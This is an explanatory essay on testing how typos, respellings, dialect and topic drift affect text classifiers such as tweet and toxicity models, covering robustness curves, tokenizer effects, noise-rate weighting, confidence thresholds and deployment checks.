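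The choice of unit also affects the results in *How Perturbations Propagate*, where Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much GPT-2's output changed on a scale from 0 to 1. At a setting of 5%, the change was 0.54 for random character substitution and 0.21 for random word replacement. But substituting 5% of characters puts errors in about 23% of five-letter words. With 30% of words replaced, the change was 0.57, close to the result for character noise. Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's internal layers on noisy and clean text, and found them least similar under character errors and keyboard typos. They warn that this is partly due to misalignment. A typo adds tokens, so the tenth tokens of the noisy and clean texts may belong to different words.

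### Words that carry the label

How much a typo lowers accuracy depends heavily on which word it affects. In the film-review test by Sun and colleagues, one typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 points, while ten typos in the least influential words lowered it by only nine. Random typos would cause smaller losses in both cases, because the program picked typos that would fool BERT, but the comparison still suggests that the choice of word matters.

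Misspelling the influential words also reduced the accuracy of an older classifier that used a separate vector for each whole word. When Sun and colleagues gave it the same misspelled reviews, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% with one typo and to 75.8% with five. They had not chosen the typos to fool this classifier, so at least some of the words BERT relied on must have carried sentiment in general.

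A simple probability model shows why this puts short tweets at risk. Suppose a text has *k* decisive words, any one of which is enough to identify the label. Noise ruins each of them independently with probability *r*. If all of them are ruined, the classifier guesses and is right with probability *g*. With a clean accuracy of $A_0$, the accuracy under noise is

$$A(r) = A_0-(A_0-g)\,r^k$$

For a clean accuracy of 90% and two equally common labels, this gives:

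| Decisive words | 10% ruined | 20% ruined | 40% ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.6% |

Ruining a fifth of the words lowers accuracy by eight points on tweets with one decisive word, but by almost nothing on reviews with five. As more words are ruined, accuracy falls in a straight line when there is one decisive word, but stays nearly flat at first when there are several. In a test set that mixes the two, most of the early loss comes from tweets with one decisive word.

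The probability *r* is the chance that a word is ruined, not just misspelled. If 60% of misspellings ruin the word, as estimated from BERT's results on single adjectives, then misspelling 20% of words ruins 12% of all words. Accuracy on tweets with one decisive word then falls by 4.8 points, compared with 8 points if the program deletes the same words.

A real review may contain both praise and criticism, so losing a few words of praise can change how it is classified. The published evidence is mixed on whether texts with more clues withstand errors better. Tao and colleagues' test of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters supports the idea. They used the same kind of noise on two tasks. When 20% of characters were wrong, the model's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics stayed at its clean-text level of 76%, while its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91% to 71%. A news article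 usually has many words that indicate its topic, but a one-sentence review may depend on a single adjective.

Li and colleagues found the same contrast for BERT, which lost 6 or 7 points on news and 22 to 30 on film reviews, depending on the type of error. But RoBERTa lost about as much on news (18 or 19 points) as on reviews (13 to 19). BERT's score fell faster on the long reviews in *Noisy Text Data* than on single sentences, which is stronger evidence against the model, although the noisy training data makes that result hard to interpret. Typos also split words into more tokens, and BERT accepts at most 512, so the end of a long review may have been cut off. None of these tests varied only the length of the text or the number of decisive words.

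### Models that process characters

If the tokenizer causes part of the loss, a model that processes text one character at a time should lose less. Tao and colleagues gave one such model, CANINE, the same additional training as three subword models, including BERT and RoBERTa. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49 to 55%. Under word deletion, all four kept 85 to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character errors.

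CANINE, which processes characters instead of subwords, lost 30% of its score, while the subword models lost 47% on average. Processing characters therefore avoided a little over a third of the loss, but this is a rough estimate because CANINE's original training also differed from that of the other models.

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary BERT with a version that builds each word's vector from its letters, after training both on the same text. Both models had to decide how two sentences about a patient were related. The character-based version was less than one point ahead on clean text and about five points ahead when 40% of the test words were misspelled, which is a modest advantage with so many errors.

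In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) found almost no such advantage. They trained 14 language models with the same design and sources of text but different tokenizers. One model processed text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. On English questions with typos, scanning errors and irregular spacing, it lost 14% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 15% for all 14 models. The smallest loss, 10%, came from a model with a subword tokenizer that tends to divide the same word consistently. The English questions were variations on only 40 originals, so small differences may be due to chance. But the results don't suggest that removing subwords is enough to protect a model from typos.

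Another approach keeps the subwords but varies how the tokenizer cuts words during training. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) reports that in machine translation, with errors in about 10% of the words, ordinary models lost about 3 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Models trained with varied cuts lost 1.7 to 2.2 points, or 28 to 44% less, although their training text contained no added misspellings. This reduction is close to the one-third estimate from CANINE, though translation quality and sentence similarity are very different measures.

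Language models can also handle correctly spelled text that is split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split such text into random valid pieces and found that Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1 87.7%, and OLMo-2 73.1%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers an explanation: the model reconstructs whole words from their pieces as text passes through its layers. Pieces that spell "nature" contain all the letters needed to reconstruct it, but the typo "natuee", split into "nat", "ue" and "e", is missing the "r". Much of the damage from a typo may therefore come from the wrong letters rather than the extra pieces.

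### Training on noisy text

If a classifier can learn to label misspelled tweets correctly by training on noisy text, the information was still in the text and the original classifier had failed to use it. Tao and colleagues trained two versions of BERT to recognise similar sentences, one of them with character errors in half of its training pairs. The noisy training reduced the decay rate under character noise from 8.4 to 6.2. At 10% noise, the version trained with errors kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other version.

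The gain from training on noisy text was larger for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews. With 30% of characters wrong, the version trained on clean text was 55% accurate, close to guessing, and the version trained on noisy text was 74% accurate. About 83% of five-letter words contain an error at that noise level, but the sentiment of many reviews was evidently still detectable. Both versions were 91% accurate on clean reviews. On news topics, however, training on noisy text lowered accuracy on clean text from 76% to 72% and raised accuracy at 30% noise by only five points.

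A classifier trained on noisy tweets also needs to be tested on a different kind of error, because it may have learned the patterns of one typo program. If the program only substitutes neighbouring keys and never changes the first letter, the classifier can learn to rely on first letters and to treat "r" and "e" as interchangeable. It will then do well on new tweets altered by the same program, but when a letter is missing or autocorrect inserts the wrong word, it may do no better than it did before training on noise.

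Tao and colleagues found that training BERT on character errors helped only with character errors. In their language models, however, training on word noise reduced the effect of character noise as much as training on character noise did, although the two groups contained different numbers of models. Because it is hard to predict which gains will carry over to other errors, the tester should leave at least one kind of error, such as letter swaps, out of training. Suppose the original classifier loses 11 points of accuracy from substitutions and 11 from swaps. After training on substitutions, it loses 3 points from substitutions and 10 from swaps. Most of what it learned is then specific to substitutions, and the 3-point loss is weak evidence of robustness to typos in general.

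### Checks for telling the causes apart

The most useful check is to pick a random set of words in each tweet and alter the same words in three ways. The accuracies here are invented:

| Change to the chosen words | What the classifier loses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 80.0% |
| Same spelling, cut into different tokens | The usual tokens | 78.5% |
| One typo in each | The usual tokens and some correct letters | 75.0% |
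| Replaced by a token for an unknown or hidden word | The whole word | 74.0% |

Splitting the same words into different pieces, without typos, lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, so unusual pieces explain only part of the five-point loss from typos. Replacing the words with a placeholder, which keeps the word count the same, unlike deletion, lowers accuracy by six points. This is only one point more than the loss from misspelling them, so the classifier gets little information from the misspelled versions. If typos lowered accuracy more than removing the words did, the pieces would be pushing the classifier toward wrong labels as well as hiding the original words.

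To cut words differently, the tester has to give the model tokens directly, because the tokenizer would restore the usual cuts. The new cuts should produce about as many pieces as the typos do. Otherwise, the tester could wrongly conclude that the cuts cause all of the damage from typos. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, changing the cuts did more harm on programming problems than adding typos, but it also lengthened the prompts more.

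To measure the effect of decisive words, the tester can remove each word from a clean tweet in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. The tester then puts a random typo in the word with the largest effect in one run, and in a randomly chosen other word in a second run. A large accuracy gap between the two runs means that the loss depends on a few words. Ranking the words with a second classifier is better, because the ranking then doesn't simply reflect the weaknesses of the one under test. These results don't belong on the robustness curve, because not all the typos fall on randomly chosen words.

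A tester can use the same ranking to check the probability model by dividing the tweets into those with one influential word and those with several, then comparing how much accuracy each group loses under random typos. If the first group loses much more, the lack of other clues is an important cause. Comparing short and long tweets is easier but less informative, because a long tweet may still depend on one word.

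The tester can also use the saved predictions, without new runs, to check whether the tokenizer contributes to the loss. Among tweets with a typo in the most influential word, the tester can compare how often the label changed when some of the word's original tokens remained and when none did. More frequent changes when none remained would suggest that the tokenizer contributes. The comparison should use words of similar length, because words that start as one token are usually shorter, and a single error damages a larger share of a short word.

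These checks also help in choosing a remedy. A spelling corrector or training on noisy text may help if the classifier has trouble with misspelled words that people can still read, but neither can reliably recover the correct label when the only word that determines it is missing or unreadable.

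## What a robustness curve says about real use

People usually draw a robustness curve to predict how reliable a tweet classifier will be on new tweets. Of two classifiers, they expect the one with the flatter curve to be more reliable. For this prediction to hold, the errors added in the test must resemble the ones people make, and new tweets must contain about as many errors as the test adds. The errors must also fall evenly across users and classes, and the new tweets must not differ from the test tweets in any other way.

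None of the tweet studies above checked this prediction against live posts, but researchers have checked a similar one for photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on artificially altered photographs and on new, unaltered photographs from other collections. Robustness to the artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness on the new photographs. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on them much better. Among 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness, it explained at least 95% of the variation in accuracy on three of four new collections, and 83% on the fourth.

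Taori and colleagues therefore measure robustness relative to clean accuracy. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new photographs, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where β gives the accuracy on new photographs that is typical for that clean accuracy. Estimating β takes dozens of classifiers, so a tester with only two can't use this measure.

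Robustness to artificial changes sometimes predicts robustness to real ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, and reports that a better choice of corruptions improves the prediction. A tweet classifier's accuracy on random typos may therefore predict its accuracy on real typos, but there is less reason to expect it to predict accuracy on a new topic.

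### Synthetic and natural typos

The closest comparison of simulated and human typos uses questions about encyclopedia articles. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) gave each word a 25% chance of a neighbouring-key typo. They also had three people retype the same 1,190 questions without seeing what they typed, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. The losses are averages over four question-answering systems.

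| | Synthetic typos | Natural typos |
|---|---|---|
| Words corrupted | About 25% | About 9% |
| Loss of F1 | 11.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Loss for each 1% of words | 0.44 points | 0.27 points |

Synthetic typos lowered accuracy more than four times as much, but mostly because there were more of them. If the loss is proportional to the number of typos, synthetic typos in 9% of the words would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points. In that case, the number of typos accounts for about 7 points of the 8.7-point gap, and differences in their kind and position account for less than 2.

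A synthetic test can also be too mild. Some people dictate their posts, and Ravichander and colleagues also tested dictated questions. When a computer voice read the questions aloud, Google's speech recogniser got 17% of the words wrong and the systems lost 5.3 points on average. With human speakers, it got 31% wrong and the systems lost 13.9 points.

Ravichander and colleagues defend synthetic tests as a way to choose between models, because the four systems ranked in the same order under synthetic and natural noise. This is only limited evidence, since most of that order was already clear from the clean scores. Only BERT and RoBERTa were nearly level on clean questions, with F1 scores of 84.7 and 84.4. RoBERTa was ahead under both kinds of typo, so the synthetic test did predict the natural result for that pair. The ranking by how much each system's score fell was less stable. BERT lost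 slightly less than BiDAF-ELMo, an older system, from synthetic typos, but slightly more from natural ones.

Research on machine translation is divided on whether training on synthetic errors helps with natural ones. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that no model trained only on synthetic noise did well on natural noise. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% were based on how words sound and 32% were missing letters, and the synthetic noise imitated neither directly. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results from a mixture that left 60% of words clean and applied each of four kinds of spelling error to 10% of words.

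More recent evidence also favours a realistic mixture of errors. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava and colleagues used 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into a translation website, and corrected versions of them. The errors lowered an ordinary translation model's score by 7.6 BLEU points, but lowered the score by only 3.5 points for a model trained with simulated errors based on real ones. A tweet test is therefore more likely to be informative if it includes missing letters and misspellings based on sound, such as "definately", as well as slips to a neighbouring key.

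### Deliberate respellings

Some misspellings are deliberate. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences by grouping words that sound alike and differ by only a few letters. People write "democRATs" to insult, "diiirty" for emphasis and "mor0ns" to get past a filter.

Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the respellings produced by TextBugger, a program for attacking classifiers. For five common offensive words, 51.6% of the program's respellings had each been used by at least 50 Reddit users. For a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of its respellings appeared in 34 million news comments. Random typos may still be realistic, because a word has so many possible typos that any particular one is rare. But people who disguise words often reuse the same spellings, which a random program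 will seldom produce.

A more serious difference is that people choose which words to disguise. Someone trying to get past a hate-speech filter changes the word that the filter is likely to react to, while keeping it readable for people. A random program is no more likely to change that word than any other, including words like "those", where a misspelling wouldn't help get past the filter.

In the earlier model of decisive words, the effect of a typo depends on which word it hits. Suppose a ten-word tweet has one decisive word, a typo ruins a word 60% of the time, and accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when the decisive word is ruined. One typo then lowers expected accuracy by 2.4 points if it hits a randomly chosen word and by 24 points if it hits the decisive word, although the error strength is 10% of words in both cases.

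*NoisyHate* measures how respellings that people have used online affect the detection of toxic comments. The researchers used a BERT model to find the most important word in each comment, replaced it with one of these respellings, and asked raters whether the result was plausible, keeping 1,339 comments. Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, recognised 81.4% of the clean comments and 67.2% of the respelled ones. A RoBERTa model trained on TweetEval was the best on clean comments, at 91.5%, but recognised at most 55.7% of the respelled ones. Anyone who had chosen it for its clean accuracy would therefore have missed more respelled toxic comments than with Perspective.

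These figures help estimate how well a filter handles evasion, which a curve based on random errors can't do. They don't estimate the loss on ordinary posts, because every comment was toxic and had its most important word disguised. The raters' instructions also described "coll" for "cool" as unlikely to come from a person, though it is an ordinary typing slip.

### How many errors people make

Testers can estimate realistic error rates from texts that people have corrected. Náplava and colleagues used such texts to measure the rates of eight kinds of error, including mistakes in spelling, capitals, punctuation, spacing and word order. Their program adds errors to clean text at the measured rates, or at higher or lower ones. It also copies the variation between sentences, so some receive many errors and others none.

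| Writers | Share of words and symbols with errors |
|---|---|
| Native-speaking students, English | 4.7% |
| Learners of English, three collections | 6.6 to 11.7% |
| Native-speaking students, Czech | 5.8% |
| Web discussions, Czech | 15.6% |
| Learners of Czech | 22.1% |

These rates include grammar and punctuation errors, so they are higher than the rates for typos alone. The Czech figures also count missing accents as errors, though many people omit them on purpose online. None of the English texts are tweets, but the table still suggests that a curve's results with errors in 20 or 40% of words are a poor guide to accuracy on most English posts.

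On tasks such as translation and finding names, Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise mattered far more than the mixture of errors. They recommend testing near the noise level expected in use. In NoiseQA, too, most of the gap came from the number of typos. Both findings support using simple random errors to study accidental typos, as long as the amount of noise is realistic.

### Weighting the curve by expected noise

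A tester who knows how much noise to expect can calculate the accuracy to expect from the curve. If π(ε) is the share of live posts with strength ε, and *a*(ε) is the accuracy at that strength, expected accuracy is

$$\bar a_{\text{use}}=\sum_{\varepsilon}\pi(\varepsilon)\,a(\varepsilon)$$

Here is the calculation for classifiers A and B from the earlier example:

| Strength | Share of posts | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
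|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Weighted average | | 0.876 | 0.828 |

B has the flatter curve, but A would make about five fewer mistakes per hundred posts. As long as 70% of posts are at strength 0, A is more accurate even if all the others are at 0.30, scoring 0.798 to B's 0.786. If every post is at either 0 or 0.30, B is more accurate only when fewer than 62.5% are at 0.

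To estimate the shares, the tester can correct the accidental misspellings in a random sample of recent posts and count the changed words. With 500 posts, an estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Moving four points of weight from strength 0 to 0.10 would lower A's expected accuracy by only half a point, so the estimate doesn't have to be very precise. The tester should leave slang and dialect spellings alone, because correcting them would inflate the count.

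The test tweets already contain natural noise, so the weights should reflect only the extra noise in live posts. If live posts are as noisy as the test tweets, the expected added noise is 0 and the clean accuracy is the right estimate. The weights in the table are correct only if 30% of live posts are noisier than the test tweets by the amounts shown.

For example, suppose 5% of the words in the test tweets are misspelled, compared with 7% in live posts. The added strength ε must satisfy

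$$1-(1-0.05)(1-\varepsilon)=0.07$$

which gives about 0.021. A's curve gives an accuracy of 87.5% at that strength. Using the full 0.07 would give 81.6%, because it counts most of the natural misspellings twice.

If live posts are cleaner than the test tweets, perhaps because of better autocorrect, the curve doesn't cover them. The tester can correct the test tweets by hand and compare the classifier's accuracy on the original and corrected versions. This is also a good test of natural noise, because people made the errors and each tweet is compared with its own correction.

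All these calculations assume that misspelled posts are otherwise no harder to classify. People who write in a hurry or in anger may also leave out context or use more sarcasm, in which case the classifier will do worse on their posts than the weighted average predicts.

### Uneven effects on users and classes

An average can hide a large loss for a small group. In the table of error rates, the rate for one collection of texts by learners of English is seven percentage points higher than for native-speaking students. Classifier A loses 1.2 points of accuracy for each extra 1% of words with typos, so if that whole gap were typos, A would be about eight points less accurate for learners. If learners wrote a tenth of the posts, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point.

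Dialect is a separate problem because its spellings and grammar are not errors. Ryu and colleagues cite research in which classifiers flagged African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English. In *FLUKE* (2025), Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite film-review sentences in several ways, and had people check the results and update the labels where necessary. They then counted how often eight models switched between right and wrong answers.

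| Change to the sentence | Answers that became right or wrong |
|---|---|
| Spelling error | 2.1% |
| Casual style | 5.5% |
| Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English | 6.5% |
| Added negation | 19.1% |

The table shows that a model can handle typos well and still be unreliable on other changes. It doesn't show that dialect is harder than typos at equal strength, because each row comes from about 100 sentences and rewriting a sentence in Singlish changes more words than adding typos to it. The gap between typos and other changes may be wider in larger models. On mathematics problems, increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters cut the effect of spelling errors from 10% to 2%, but the effect of negation only from 22% to 18%.

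Noise can also push answers towards one class. Ryu and colleagues found that language models changed their answers from "neutral" to "biased" much more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. They suggest that one surviving fragment can be enough to make a passage seem biased, while a "neutral" answer depends on the whole passage. The imbalance was smaller in the more robust models.

When one class is rare, a small rise in false alarms can sharply lower the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier finds 800 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless posts. About 45% of its flags are correct. If typos raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, overall accuracy falls by only one point, but the share of correct flags drops to 29%. A tester therefore needs a separate curve for each class, and should recalculate the share of correct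 flags using the class sizes expected in live posts.

### Confidence thresholds

Many systems act on a label only when the classifier's probability for it is above a threshold, and send the other cases to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a test of such thresholds on short English and Portuguese voice-assistant commands. The researchers set each threshold on clean commands so that at least 95% of the automatic decisions would be right, then added typos and other typing noise.

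A fine-tuned version of Laya, an open-weight model, was 97.3% accurate on clean Portuguese commands and 94.4% with typos in 10% of words. The drop was modest, but its thresholds missed the 95% target in 11 of 12 noisy conditions across the two languages. Jev, a commercial model, lost 0.7 to 2.2 points on average but missed the target in 9 of 12.

Such small losses matter because some of the new mistakes still have high probabilities. If a system is right on 96% of its automatic decisions, losing two points of accuracy on them puts it below a 95% target. A typo can also change a decision that had a high probability on the clean text. When the researchers searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese commands, the typos changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned Laya's decisions. The median probability of those decisions before the typos was 0.9999.

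These typos were adversarial, so random ones would change fewer decisions. But the thresholds failed under ordinary random noise, and the same could easily happen to a tweet classifier's threshold. The remedy is to set the threshold on posts with the noise expected in use, then check it on other such posts. Thresholds also need checking in each language. Jev's threshold, set on English commands, met the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

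### New topics and new words

Even perfectly realistic typos would not reproduce most of the differences between live posts and test tweets. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) reports a related experiment, in which researchers misspelled words in news articles until as many were missing from a dictionary as in tweets, then ran a program that finds names. The program did worse on the misspelled articles than on the originals, but still better than on tweets. The remaining gap must come from other differences between news and tweets.

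Events can change what people write about within days. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election, with no typos added. Drops that large are enough to outweigh any advantage from a flatter curve.

Hate speech also changes over time, and *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. They attribute such declines to changes in language, such as "gammon" becoming a political insult.

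Much of GPT-4o's decline probably comes from a change in class balance. The scores of a model that called every post harmless imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. Given that fall, a classifier that recognised hateful and harmless posts as well as GPT-4o did in 2017 would have scored about 0.63 in 2022. Class balance therefore accounts for roughly 13 of the 16 points, and changing language for at most a small part of the drop.

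Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by comparing pairs of sentences. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that has the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o changed its label 9.4% of the time. A typo test can't reveal this weakness, because the new words are spelled correctly.

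### What random tests are good for

Once a tester has labelled tweets and a program that adds random typos, producing a new curve takes only computing time, whereas natural errors have to be collected and people have to check disguised words. The tester can also make enough altered copies to make the error bars as narrow as needed, or focus on one kind of error to find out why accuracy falls.

Random-error tests are also repeatable, so they are good at exposing regressions, the faults that a change to a working system introduces. The tester saves the altered tweets and runs them again whenever someone retrains the classifier, replaces its tokenizer or edits its cleaning program. If the old version loses two points of accuracy when 5% of words contain errors and the new one loses six, something has gone wrong. The typos don't have to be perfectly realistic for this comparison, because both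 versions receive the same ones.

Regular testing is especially useful for commercial systems because they can change without the user doing anything, and a published curve may no longer describe the version in use. *NoisyHate* gives the example of a comment containing "idiiot", which Perspective had scored at 0.20 for toxicity in an earlier study but scored at 0.88 by 2022.

A bad result is often more informative than a good one. If a classifier loses ten points of accuracy from light typos that people can easily read, it is likely to struggle with real misspellings too. A classifier that loses only one point may still fail on disguised words, dialect or new topics in the news.

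### From the curve to a deployment decision

On its own, a curve supports a narrow claim, such as: "On these tweets, random neighbouring-key typos in 5% of words lowered accuracy by 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 4.3." It also supports the claim that one classifier lost less than another on the same altered tweets, if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Broader claims need other tests:

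| Claim about live posts | Further test |
|---|---|
| The classifier copes with accidental typos | Real misspelled tweets and hand-corrected copies |
| It will reach a certain accuracy | A labelled random sample of recent posts |
| It is hard to evade | Human respellings of decisive words, and an adversarial search |
| It works equally well for different users | Separate results for dialects and second-language writers |
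| It finds a rare class reliably | Separate error rates for that class, from enough examples |
| Its confident decisions are safe to automate | Thresholds checked on noisy, recent posts |
| It will stay accurate | New labelled samples at regular intervals |

The labelled sample of recent posts should come first, because it includes real typos, slang and new topics in their actual proportions. With 1,000 posts and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. But if only 1% of posts are hateful, the sample will contain about ten of them, far too few to measure how many the classifier misses. The tester then has to label extra posts that are more likely to be hateful, including some the classifier didn't flag, and weight the results to match the true proportions.
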